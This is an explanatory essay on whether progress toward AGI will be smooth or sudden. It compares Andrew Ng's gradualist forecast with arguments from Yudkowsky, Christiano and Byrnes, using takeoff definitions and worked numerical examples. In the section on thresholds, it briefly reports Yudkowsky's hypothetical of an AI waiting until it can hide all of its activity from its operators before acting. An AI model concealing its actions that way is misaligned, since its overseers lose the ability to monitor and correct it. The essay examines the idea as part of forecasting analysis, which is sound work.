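# Will AI progress toward AGI be smooth or sudden, and could steady improvement still look sudden?

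## What do "smooth", "fast" and "discontinuous" progress mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Researchers disagree about both when and how it will arrive. Some, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, expect a long series of small improvements. Others expect a sudden jump, or small improvements that follow one another so quickly that most people will experience them as a jump. The difference matters because gradual progress would give developers and governments weaker systems to learn from before stronger ones existed.

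Part of the disagreement is about words. "Slow", "smooth", "gradual" and "continuous" mean different things, and so do "fast", "sudden" and "discontinuous". People in this debate use the words in each group interchangeably, and have wasted a good deal of argument as a result.

### AGI, capability, compute and takeoff

The definition of AGI above is Ng's. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually rely on a much lower bar. Some researchers also use weaker definitions. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. Even on the same progress curve, AI could reach "most work" and "any task" years apart.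 In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the wording shifted the median answer by decades, from 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task to 2116 for the full automation of labor.

Capability is what an AI system can do, measured by its success on stated tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A forecast of how long takeoff will last is separate from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2060 followed by a one-week takeoff, or AGI next year followed by a much slower one.

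### Speed, continuity and predictability

On a graph of AI capability scores over time, speed is how steeply the curve rises. Continuity is the absence of jumps, meaning gains far out of proportion to the ones just before them. Predictability is whether someone could draw the next stretch of the curve from the data so far.

A curve can be continuous and very fast. Suppose a score keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. No step departs sharply from the previous one, but the intervals add up to only two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so the score would pass any level within that time. This is called hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, by contrast, the doubling time stays fixed. A real process could follow a hyperbola for long enough to matter, though it could not do so indefinitely.

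Suppose a score rises one point a year for twenty years, gains fifteen points in a single week, and then rises one point a year for another twenty. Progress is slow overall, at 55 points in four decades, but it includes a real jump.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, illustrates all four combinations of slow or fast with continuous or discontinuous, and notes that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. The chapter describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". This shorthand is useful, but it treats predictability as part of continuity, and progress can have one without the other. If a company released one model every January, each scoring ten points higher than the last, scores would jump once a year, but the jumps would be easy to predict. An S-shaped curve has no jumps, but it is very hard to tell from early data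 alone where it will bend and level off.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Real data come as separate points, and one can always draw an unbroken line through them. So the mathematical notion of continuity can't settle whether a technology jumped. AI Impacts, a research project that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, uses a more practical test. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses a jump as the number of years by which progress ran ahead of its earlier trend:

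discontinuity = (new score − last score) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

In an invented example, the best AI system scores 10 out of 100 on a test in 2016, 13 in 2018 and 18 in 2020, an average gain of two points a year. In 2022, a new system scores 48. That 30-point gain equals 15 years of progress at the old rate. The old trend would have added four points, or two years of progress, between 2020 and 2022. The convention subtracts those two years, so the discontinuity is 15 − 2 = 13 years.

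Because the measure subtracts the time that has passed, it comes out at zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in a day. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves this subtraction out of its definition, and puts a 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the same series of ratings but reports a four-year jump. Subtracting the one year between annual ratings would account for most of the difference.

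AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it amounts to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it amounts to at least a hundred. It counts as "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, since a point off the line is not surprising when the earlier data were sparse or erratic. AI Impacts also excludes a quantity's first rise above zero, because otherwise the first scooter of any brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

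Under these rules, the invented jump of 13 years is substantial if the earlier trend is treated as a straight line. But the three early scores fit an exponential curve about as well, with growth of roughly 16 percent a year. At that rate, going from 18 to 48 would take 6.7 years. Since the actual rise took two years, the discontinuity is only 4.7 years, well under the threshold. AI Impacts leans toward the exponential in ambiguous cases, so it would record no substantial jump here.

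The same thing happens with real technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project last substantially updated in 2020, contains several cases where a different metric or trend line changes the answer:

| Case | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage of the largest Royal Navy ships, 1637–1876 | Linear or exponential trend: eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years | Hyperbolic trend: no jump above ten years |
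| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Exponential trend: about 400 years | Hyperbolic trend: 11 or 13 years |
| Land speed records | One linear trend: no jump above ten years | Several linear trends: jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive: about 7,000 years | Cost-effectiveness: no clear progress |
| Eiffel Tower | Tallest structure ever built: about 10,000 years | Tallest freestanding structure then in existence: 54 years |

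Energy per weight is a sensible measure if the question is what one bomber can destroy, and cost-effectiveness is sensible if the question is what a war ministry can afford. The choice of trend line is harder to defend, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any jump after the fact. AI Impacts therefore assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else. As a result, a smooth hyperbolic acceleration, like that of the warships, can show up as a string of discontinuities.

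The investigation covered 38 trends, which the researchers picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and ten events produced a robust jump of a century or more. So big jumps happen, but they are not how technology normally advances, even in a sample chosen to favor them.

The measure has two limits that matter for AI. First, it captures a jump in level but not a change in the rate of progress, which is sometimes the larger event. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of trend. More importantly, the record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and from then on it rose by 129 a year. Second, a "year of progress" is larger in a field that is already moving fast, so a gain that upends an industry may come to only a year or two on this scale. AlexNet, the neural network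 that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, was not a ten-year discontinuity in error rates, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

### Why "slow takeoff" is extremely fast

The best-known definition of slow takeoff is based on economic output instead of test scores. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2018, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes it in full. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

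Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. For comparison, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0 percent for 2026, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported an increase in that forecast to 3.1 percent in October. At 3.1 percent, output takes about 23 years to double. A "slow" takeoff therefore means growth at six times today's pace, possibly followed by a doubling within a single year. What makes it slow is that the world passes through the merely very fast stage first. In Christiano's contrasting picture of a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over in a written exchange, growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden jump, rejected even that picture, and expected growth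 to look ordinary until the world abruptly ended.)

Few takeoffs in history would fail Christiano's test. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling over a period at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the records are thin, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It found none during the Industrial Revolution. A takeoff could therefore count as slow under this definition even if it transformed the world as thoroughly as industrialization did and many times faster.

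Other writers have used "slow" to mean very different speeds. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view in which the world still goes from automated science to something out of science fiction within years.

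In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon argues that newcomers, including policymakers, will take "slow" to mean "later" or "longer", when it may well mean neither. If useful AI arrives gradually, it can speed up AI research along the way, and the process may finish sooner than one in which AI contributes little until the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that gradual progress can still be fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimeter but still very steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years.

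Christiano's test has another weakness. It measures AI's economic effects, and *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that these can jump even when AI improves gradually. In an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 1 unit of a world output of 100 and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output in successive years is 100, 112, 205 and 1,108. Output first doubles within a single year soon after it passes 112, rising from about 115 to about 230. At the start of that rise, it is only about 26 percent higher than four years earlier. No four-year doubling has come first, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate.

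### The trouble with "continuous takeoff"

"Continuous takeoff" came into use partly to avoid the confusion over "slow", but critics of the term argue that the two sides don't really disagree about continuity. Both can describe AI progress as a series of separate advances, which isn't continuous in the mathematical sense. One side expects frequent, modest advances, and the other expects rare ones that change a great deal. On this view, the underlying question is how much future progress will resemble past progress. "Continuous" is a poor name for that because the staircase is discontinuous but easy to forecast, while the S-curve is continuous but forecasts of it can fail completely. Critics have suggested "regular" and "irregular" instead.

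The objection is right about prediction, and it is also why agreeing that progress is continuous settles so little. Yudkowsky grants that one hour before the first nuclear reactor, there was a precursor that could almost sustain a chain reaction. He and Christiano could both call that continuous, but the precursor would have been useless as a warning. Still, "continuous" distinguishes a steep climb from a leap, which "regular" doesn't.

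### A jump in the curve and a jump in what people see

People outside the laboratories see only some points on the capability curve, often late, and they notice effects more than test scores. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact on the world increases. Planned Obsolescence gives an example in which these speeds differ greatly. On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. Cotra remarks that a graph of the AI's cognitive abilities over those years would climb rapidly but smoothly, and that the graph of physical technology better conveys how the takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. AI Impacts says that such a feedback loop would not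 strictly be a discontinuity but could be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective."

Suppose a laboratory tests its best internal system every three months and gets 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, but publishes only the first and last results. The public sees a single jump of 20 points, while the staff saw four equal steps. Now suppose a second laboratory publishes the same two results, but its internal scores were 40, 41, 42, 43 and 60. Its last step is a real discontinuity, and would surprise the staff as much as the public. At the previous rate of four points a year, the final 17-point gain would have taken four years and three months. It took three months, so the discontinuity is four years.

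## What does Andrew Ng expect, and on what grounds?

Andrew Ng founded the Google Brain research team, co-founded the online-course company Coursera and writes regular letters about AI for the newsletter *The Batch*. In a LinkedIn post quoted in *What AI tech leaders say about AGI* (Wright, 2024), he wrote, "When we get to AGI, it will have come slowly, not overnight." He predicted "numerous steps forward" that would make AI systems more intelligent bit by bit.

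Ng expects progress toward AGI to come in many steps, with no single step carrying AI most of the way. He also expects those steps to take a long time. Either claim could be right without the other. If a thousand small improvements produced AGI by 2030, Ng would be right about the steps but wrong about the timing. If AI stalled for forty years and one discovery then produced AGI within a month, he would be right only about the timing.

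### "Decades away"

Ng took AGI seriously long before most of the field did. In a 2010 proposal to Google, he argued that training neural networks on vast amounts of data could lead to AGI, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. In the profile, he still saw no reason why AI wouldn't get there, but said that "someday feels quite far". In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter from about the same time, he described the previous twelve months as one year of progress in "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". Taken literally, this puts AGI between the 2070s and the 2120s.

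Ng's later statements are vaguer. In January 2024, Ng wrote in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI was at least decades away. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, a letter from around the end of 2025, Ng called it "decades away or longer". In a February 2026 interview, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, Ng said it was "closer than before, yet many decades away". Ng still expected a wait of decades in an August 28 podcast interview, excerpted in NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026).

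So Ng's estimate has hardly moved in two and a half years. That may be reasonable, since someone who expects a 50-year journey needn't change the forecast much after two or three years. But the forecast is hard to check, because "many decades" could mean 2055 or 2120, and Ng gives no odds on an earlier date. Ng does sometimes give odds on other questions; Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalls Ng telling a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was about one in 10 million. Odds on an earlier date matter because someone whose best guess is distant may still see a real chance of AGI much sooner. PYMNTS notes that the AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 also put a 10 percent chance on 2027.

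Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, shared a stage with Ng in August 2026 and expected a much shorter wait. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* quotes Hinton's guess that AI will be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less". Hinton disagrees with Ng about pace, but he could accept everything Ng says about steps and still give that answer.

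### What the estimate rests on

Part of the gap comes from Ng's demanding definition of AGI. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos in January, gives two of his examples of what an AGI must be able to do: spend five years on a PhD thesis, and learn within minutes to drive a truck through a jungle. Ng defends this high bar by arguing that most people already understand the term this way. If a company quietly adopts an easier definition and then announces success, the public will think it has met the harder one. In his 2024 letter, Ng compares this to an episode about ten years earlier, when news outlets reported that a robot had passed a "mirror test" and was therefore self-aware, although building a robot that recognizes its own reflection isn't very hard.

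The same thing happened with AGI in March 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Ng attributed his disagreement with Huang to different definitions of AGI, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026).

A high bar for AGI makes its date later but doesn't determine how much happens before then. AI could take over most office work and still fail with the truck. Ng doesn't deny this, and said at Davos that automating and redesigning business processes would keep everyone busy for a decade even without AGI. So even if AGI by his definition is decades away, it doesn't follow that the coming years will be calm.

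Ng also thinks that essential inventions are missing. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter from around 2022, predicts that AGI will come from "some combination of learning algorithms, likely yet to be invented". In 2023 Ng told TIME that scaling up existing transformer networks, the design behind today's language models, wouldn't be enough without further breakthroughs. At Davos, Ng said that no existing technology is a path to AGI by itself and that nobody knows what the missing breakthroughs are. Ng still expects more gains from larger models, and founded Google Brain to build very large neural networks when colleagues called that a bad career move.

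The missing inventions are a fair reason to expect a long wait, but they fit poorly with Ng's claim that progress will be gradual. People who expect a sudden jump have in mind just this kind of breakthrough, one that nobody can describe in advance. Ng's best answer is probably that AGI will take a "combination" of inventions, the word he used in his 2022 letter. If AGI needs several inventions and each helps only partly, progress will still look like a series of steps. Ng's example of a "baby step" is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model draws one conclusion and uses it to reach the next. This improved models' reasoning without transforming them. But nobody knows how many inventions are missing, so a single one might be enough.

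Ng also bases his expectations on his experience building AI systems. In November 2025, he said the training recipes were so complex, and the work so manual, that "there's no way" they would lead to AGI by themselves, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*. Applying a finished model takes labor too. One of Ng's teams built a decent AI résumé screener, but only after a lot of customization, and Ng wouldn't trust a leading language model by itself to screen résumés or even to order lunch. The underlying weakness is in how AI systems learn. A junior recruiter gets better at screening by doing it and hearing what the boss thinks of the results, but according to *Don't Believe The Hype!*, developers have only a few inefficient tools for getting an AI system to learn this way.

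Finally, Ng has seen excitement about AGI come and go. *AGI Progress Report* recalls the grand claims around IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and around DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. The 2022 letter compares AGI to cold fusion, where repeated disappointments made even responsible scientists wary of discussing the subject. This history is the weakest of Ng's grounds, because earlier false alarms are a good reason to distrust a press release but little evidence of how far away AGI is now. They haven't been a good basis for predicting the hype, either. Wright reports that Ng expected interest in AGI to wane as generative AI reached its limits. Two years later, in *The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng* (2026), an onstage interview in June, Ng said that the hype had exceeded expectations.

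### The Turing-AGI Test

To settle claims that someone has built AGI, Ng proposed a new test in January 2026. Alan Turing's original test asks whether a computer can pass for a human in a text conversation. The Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, showed that imitating human typing errors was a good way to fool the judges. Ng's version, the Turing-AGI Test, measures useful work instead:

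1. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, and doesn't reveal it in advance.
3. The subject goes through the assignment, which may begin with training. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-center operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way.
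4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The secrecy makes it harder for AI companies to tune their models to the test. They end up doing this with ordinary benchmarks, at least indirectly, because developers fix the questions beforehand. A fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of what people can do, whereas a judge can look for weak spots. Because the assignment includes training and feedback, the test also measures the ability Ng considers weakest in current systems.

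Passing the test would be impressive, but it would show less than the test's name suggests. If an AI trained for two days and then handled calls as well as an experienced operator, it would have shown that it could learn that job. To show that it could learn any remote job, it would have to pass with many judges and many unrelated assignments, and Ng doesn't say in his letter how many. Even that would fall short of Ng's own definition of AGI, because a test that lasts a few days and takes place over Zoom can't cover five years of research or driving a truck.

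The date of the first pass also wouldn't show whether progress had been smooth or sudden. The test has only two outcomes, so an AI that improved by the same small amount every month would fail repeatedly and then pass one month, and newspapers would report a breakthrough.

### Do many steps take a long time?

Gradual progress toward AGI takes a long time only if each step is slow. Suppose, based on the upper end of Ng's 2023 estimate, that the road to AGI consists of 100 equal steps and that the first took a year. At a constant pace, all 100 steps take a century. If each step takes 5 percent less time than the one before, they take about 20 years, and the last 50 all fall within the final 17 months. If each step takes 5 percent longer than the one before, they take about 2,600 years. Ng's claim about the shape of progress is true in all three cases, so it can't support his claim about its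 pace. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* also treats AI's speed and the length of the road as separate matters, and asks whether AI might become smart enough to speed up its own development.

The case with shortening steps is also a problem for Ng's view of safety. In the August podcast, Ng compared AI to aviation. Early airplanes crashed and people died, but engineers learned from the crashes, and flying is now safe enough that most passengers hardly worry. This is a good argument for small steps, as long as engineers have time to study one crash before the next model of airplane takes off. In this case, there are 50 steps in 17 months, so a new one arrives about every ten days on average, and the last few are only two or three days apart.

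Ng's best reply is that speeding up one part of a job mostly moves the delay elsewhere. In the June interview, he said that when writing software becomes 10 or 100 times faster, pretty much everything else becomes a bottleneck. A week's wait for the lawyers adds little to a project that takes three months to build, but a team that builds the product in a day spends most of its time waiting. Applied to AI research, this would mean that faster coding helps only until researchers are waiting for something else, such as a training run or a good idea.

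This is a serious reply, but Ng's own numbers weaken it. Three months of building plus a week of legal review takes about 98 days. If the building takes one day instead, the total is eight days, so the whole process is still about 12 times faster. People also try to shorten the step that has become the bottleneck. Ng now sets up teams of one to ten generalists who use AI to draft the marketing copy and the terms of service, so that a lawyer only has to polish the result. If AI research as a whole sped up even half as much as Ng's product example, a 50-year path to AGI would take about eight years.

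### Ng's grounds after the progress of 2026

The argument from manual labor has weakened the most, largely because of Ng's own evidence. In the June interview, Ng said that coding agents "probably took off faster than I would have guessed". Ng thinks it is an exaggeration to say that everything in AI changes every few months, but said this does feel true of coding agents. In August, Ng added that the cost of building software had plummeted. Customizing a model for a particular business consists largely of building software around it, so AI increasingly does the labor that counted against AGI in 2025. Ng could reply that someone must still decide what to build. Ng calls this the "product management bottleneck" and says it has become much worse as coding has sped up.

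Ng's claim that AI is weak at learning from experience has held up better. In June, Ng described coding agents that couldn't use certain new software tools because the tools had appeared after the models' training data ended. Ng and a colleague responded with Context Hub, a service that gives agents up-to-date documentation and lets them send feedback to improve it. An agent given the right documentation can do the task, though the model itself has learned nothing. If good notes can replace most of what a person learns on the job, ordinary engineering could close the gap fairly soon, which would count against Ng's view. Ng would presumably answer that people can't learn some skills, such as driving a truck, from notes.

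No single achievement would meet the definition of AGI. Ng said in August that AI couldn't yet write a PhD thesis, but that is already the weaker of the two examples. Others can check a mathematics thesis line by line, and writing one takes no vehicle and little knowledge of any particular workplace. An AI that wrote excellent theses would still be some way from being able to do "any intellectual task".

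Meanwhile Ng has put more weight on a different argument. At the August event with Hinton, Ng said that people have a "context advantage" over AI because they can draw on decades of conversations and observations and a deep understanding of their own businesses (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). This is why an AI asked for ideas may offer one or two decent ones along with several that any colleague would recognize as ridiculous. Ng saw no plausible path for AI to close the gap "for many decades". On the podcast three weeks later, Ng said that much of this knowledge never reaches a computer, such as the look on a customer's face that shows they don't like the product. Ng made a weaker claim about timing there, saying that no one would solve the problem "in a few years".

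The context advantage is real, but new employees start without it too. They know nothing about the company's customers or past disputes, and they learn enough to be useful within months by sitting in meetings and making mistakes. An AI with access to the same meetings would be in a similar position if it could learn from them as well as a person does. So the advantage lasts for decades only if companies keep AI out of meetings for that long, or if AI remains bad at learning on the job. Ng can fairly say that new employees already have twenty-odd years of experience with people, which the company doesn't have to provide. But AI models are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and nobody has measured how much of that experience the text can replace. A Turing-AGI Test inside a real company, with a week of meetings as the training period, would be a reasonable way to start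 measuring this.

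## Why do some researchers expect a sudden jump?

Ng thinks AGI needs inventions nobody has made yet, but expects each one to help only a little. People who expect a jump think a single change could account for most of the progress to AGI. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky. His main opponent, Paul Christiano, thinks AI progress will speed up enormously but probably without a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

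In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a valuable thing is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and that this version is almost as valuable. An AI that fell a little short of superintelligence would therefore already transform the economy. His argument depends on investors' incentives as much as on engineering. If a company could raise a huge sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of extraordinary profits. AI would jump only if every investor missed that opportunity.

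Yudkowsky mostly accepts the first claim and rejects the second. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he argues that a system with 95 percent of the technology can have less than 10 percent of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. No earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. The rest of their debate is largely about whether AI will be like these cases.

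### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favorite example comes from human evolution:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and only about seven million years of evolution separate humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor.
2. Humans build nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Chimpanzees can't build even bad ones.
3. So a modest change in the design of a mind can vastly increase what it can do, and AI developers may come across such a change.

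Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second produced one that took over the planet. Natural selection favored human brains that were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics as well.

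Christiano replies that the comparison is misleading because evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. Large improvements in those skills could therefore lie within easy reach for millions of years without any animal gaining them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, however, do look for useful skills. If a small change made AI much more general, they would probably find it early, while their systems were still weak in other ways, and the first general AI would be unimpressive.

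Yudkowsky finds that last part plausible, but doesn't think it would add much time. Developers who saw an exciting result could give the system 100 times more compute. The system might also start with abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code. He also complains that Christiano has explained why AI might differ from evolution, but hasn't shown that AI progress would then be smooth.

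AI Impacts also doubts the example because humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share and accumulate inventions. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence for a jump in AI, because language models already learn from much of what humans have written down.

The human case shows that a small change can have a huge effect, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies would leave such a change undiscovered until their systems were already powerful. Christiano assumes in his reply that developers can measure the ability that matters, but they might overlook one that their tests didn't reward. Though *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes his reply, its argument moved its author only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

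### One missing insight

Another argument concerns how AI works rather than how brains evolved:

1. General intelligence depends on one fairly simple method.
2. Nobody has found it yet, and AI systems without it will remain shallow, however useful they become.
3. Once someone finds it, adding compute will quickly make AI far more capable.
4. So AI will jump soon after the discovery.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think intelligence might be simple. It evolved fairly quickly, and the kind of thinking needed to play Go may be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may also already be the simple method and need only more hardware and some adjustment. But in that case the insight has already been found, and the argument gives no reason to expect a jump.

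AI Impacts' main objection is that few of the many simple things people have discovered caused large jumps. Yudkowsky offers examples that did: the Wright brothers' airplane, the fission bomb, and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also describes AI systems that work only after someone tells their developers about a technique such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train.

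Christiano agrees that this happens all the time in individual projects, but not at the frontier, where developers have already made the easy improvements. He thinks AlphaGo did so well because DeepMind put a large team on a problem where individual programmers had been setting the records, and that even then it was only a few years ahead. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars in research and development, which would leave far less room for one team to leap ahead.

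In a later exchange (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, a game-playing AI, as a counterexample. It had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. This is the right kind of counterexample because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into that area, so Christiano can't attribute the jump to neglect. But the jump was in how little data an AI needed to learn simple video games, which is a long way from being able to do people's jobs.

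### When the last part works

A jump could also happen without any great discovery:

1. Some systems do almost nothing until every essential part works.
2. An AI that can replace a human worker may be such a system, since most jobs require many different skills.
3. So AI could improve steadily at every skill and still become far more useful all at once, when its weakest skill became good enough.

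Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where a small change can have a very large effect. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, one starting neutron produces a chain of about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, only 0.2 percent higher, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. He sees another threshold in concealment, because an AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything could act.

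AI Impacts uses self-driving cars as an example of uneven skills. By the time these cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at detecting bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer once the cars are common.

The usual reply is that people can supply whatever skills the machine lacks. Drivers, for example, already benefit from computer navigation without needing self-driving cars. Christiano similarly expects that by the time people leave a work process altogether, they will be adding only a little to its output. Yudkowsky answers that automobiles didn't replace horses this way. AI Impacts concedes that people can't borrow every skill from a machine, because a computer's quick reactions don't help a human who is still steering.

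Christiano's reply also depends on how AI takes over the last part of a job. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI learns to do nine of those hours' work in six minutes. The person still needs an hour for the rest, so the job now takes 66 minutes, about nine times faster. If AI then learns to do the last hour's work at the same speed, the whole job takes less than seven minutes, roughly a tenfold gain again. That second gain comes in steps if AI takes over the last hour's work a few minutes at a time, but it may come all at once if that work depends on a single skill, such as judging whether the result is right.

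Economics could smooth out some of these jumps. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful when their bullets travel just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. They would reach it sooner, but the first such guns would be so expensive that buyers would get little more for their money than before. This may have happened with nuclear weapons, which were a huge advance in explosive power per weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The argument works well for questions about economic growth, but it is less reassuring if the concern is what a weapon or an AI can do, because a bomb can destroy a city however much it costs to build.

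### Byrnes's case for a new kind of algorithm

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the jump would come from a different kind of AI, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He thinks the human brain learns in a more powerful way, with a fairly simple core, and that researchers will eventually reproduce something like it. Once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive and close to AGI, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become much better and faster than humans at nearly everything. The scenario forecast AI 2027 puts that figure at millions of person-years.

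Byrnes's estimate is so low partly because he thinks an AGI could learn new professions as people do, so nobody would have to develop a separate system for each one. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and one who wants to become an industrial designer can learn how. Byrnes also thinks language models look impressive early because they imitate human writing. An AI that had to work things out for itself would look useless for much longer, and most of the research would be done before it could compete with language models. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the remaining details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

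Critics answered with a version of Christiano's argument, that someone will have a worse algorithm before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine the worse one with language models, and its early gains would add to existing progress. An algorithm with a simple core could also take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but making them as good as they are took many years of research.

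The critics also expect the first version to need far more computing power than a human brain, perhaps a thousand times more. A company with a huge data center could then use that version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small group might build superintelligence unnoticed, but a weaker one to a jump at a large company. AI companies already have huge data centers for language models, so if the first version needed only a small part of one, the company could scale it up at once.

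Both sides use Go as evidence. One critic estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human player. If developers increased compute fivefold every year, that increase would take two to three and a half years. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which overtook those programs. The critic replied that this comparison suggests language models will do a large share of human work before the new AI arrives, so the world would already have changed greatly by then.

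Byrnes and his critics also disagreed about whether imitation would help. The critics expect developers to train the new algorithm partly on human examples so that it becomes useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hinder the algorithm, much as repeating whatever they heard by reflex would hinder a thoughtful person. Nobody can settle this without knowing more about the algorithm.

Another critic pointed out that evolution works by small changes, so the brain's method probably consists of many improvements that each helped on its own. That makes it less likely that the method works only when complete. But researchers may not copy those improvements in the order they evolved. Steam engines, for example, improved step by step from early models that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

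Byrnes's argument is coherent, but it requires a lot to be true at once: language models must fall short, the new method must be simple, and its early versions must be of little use. The third condition is the hardest to defend, because companies would have a strong incentive to find a use for those early versions. Still, the critic who made most of these objections expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. That could leave very little time to prepare, even without a jump.

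### How often has technology jumped?

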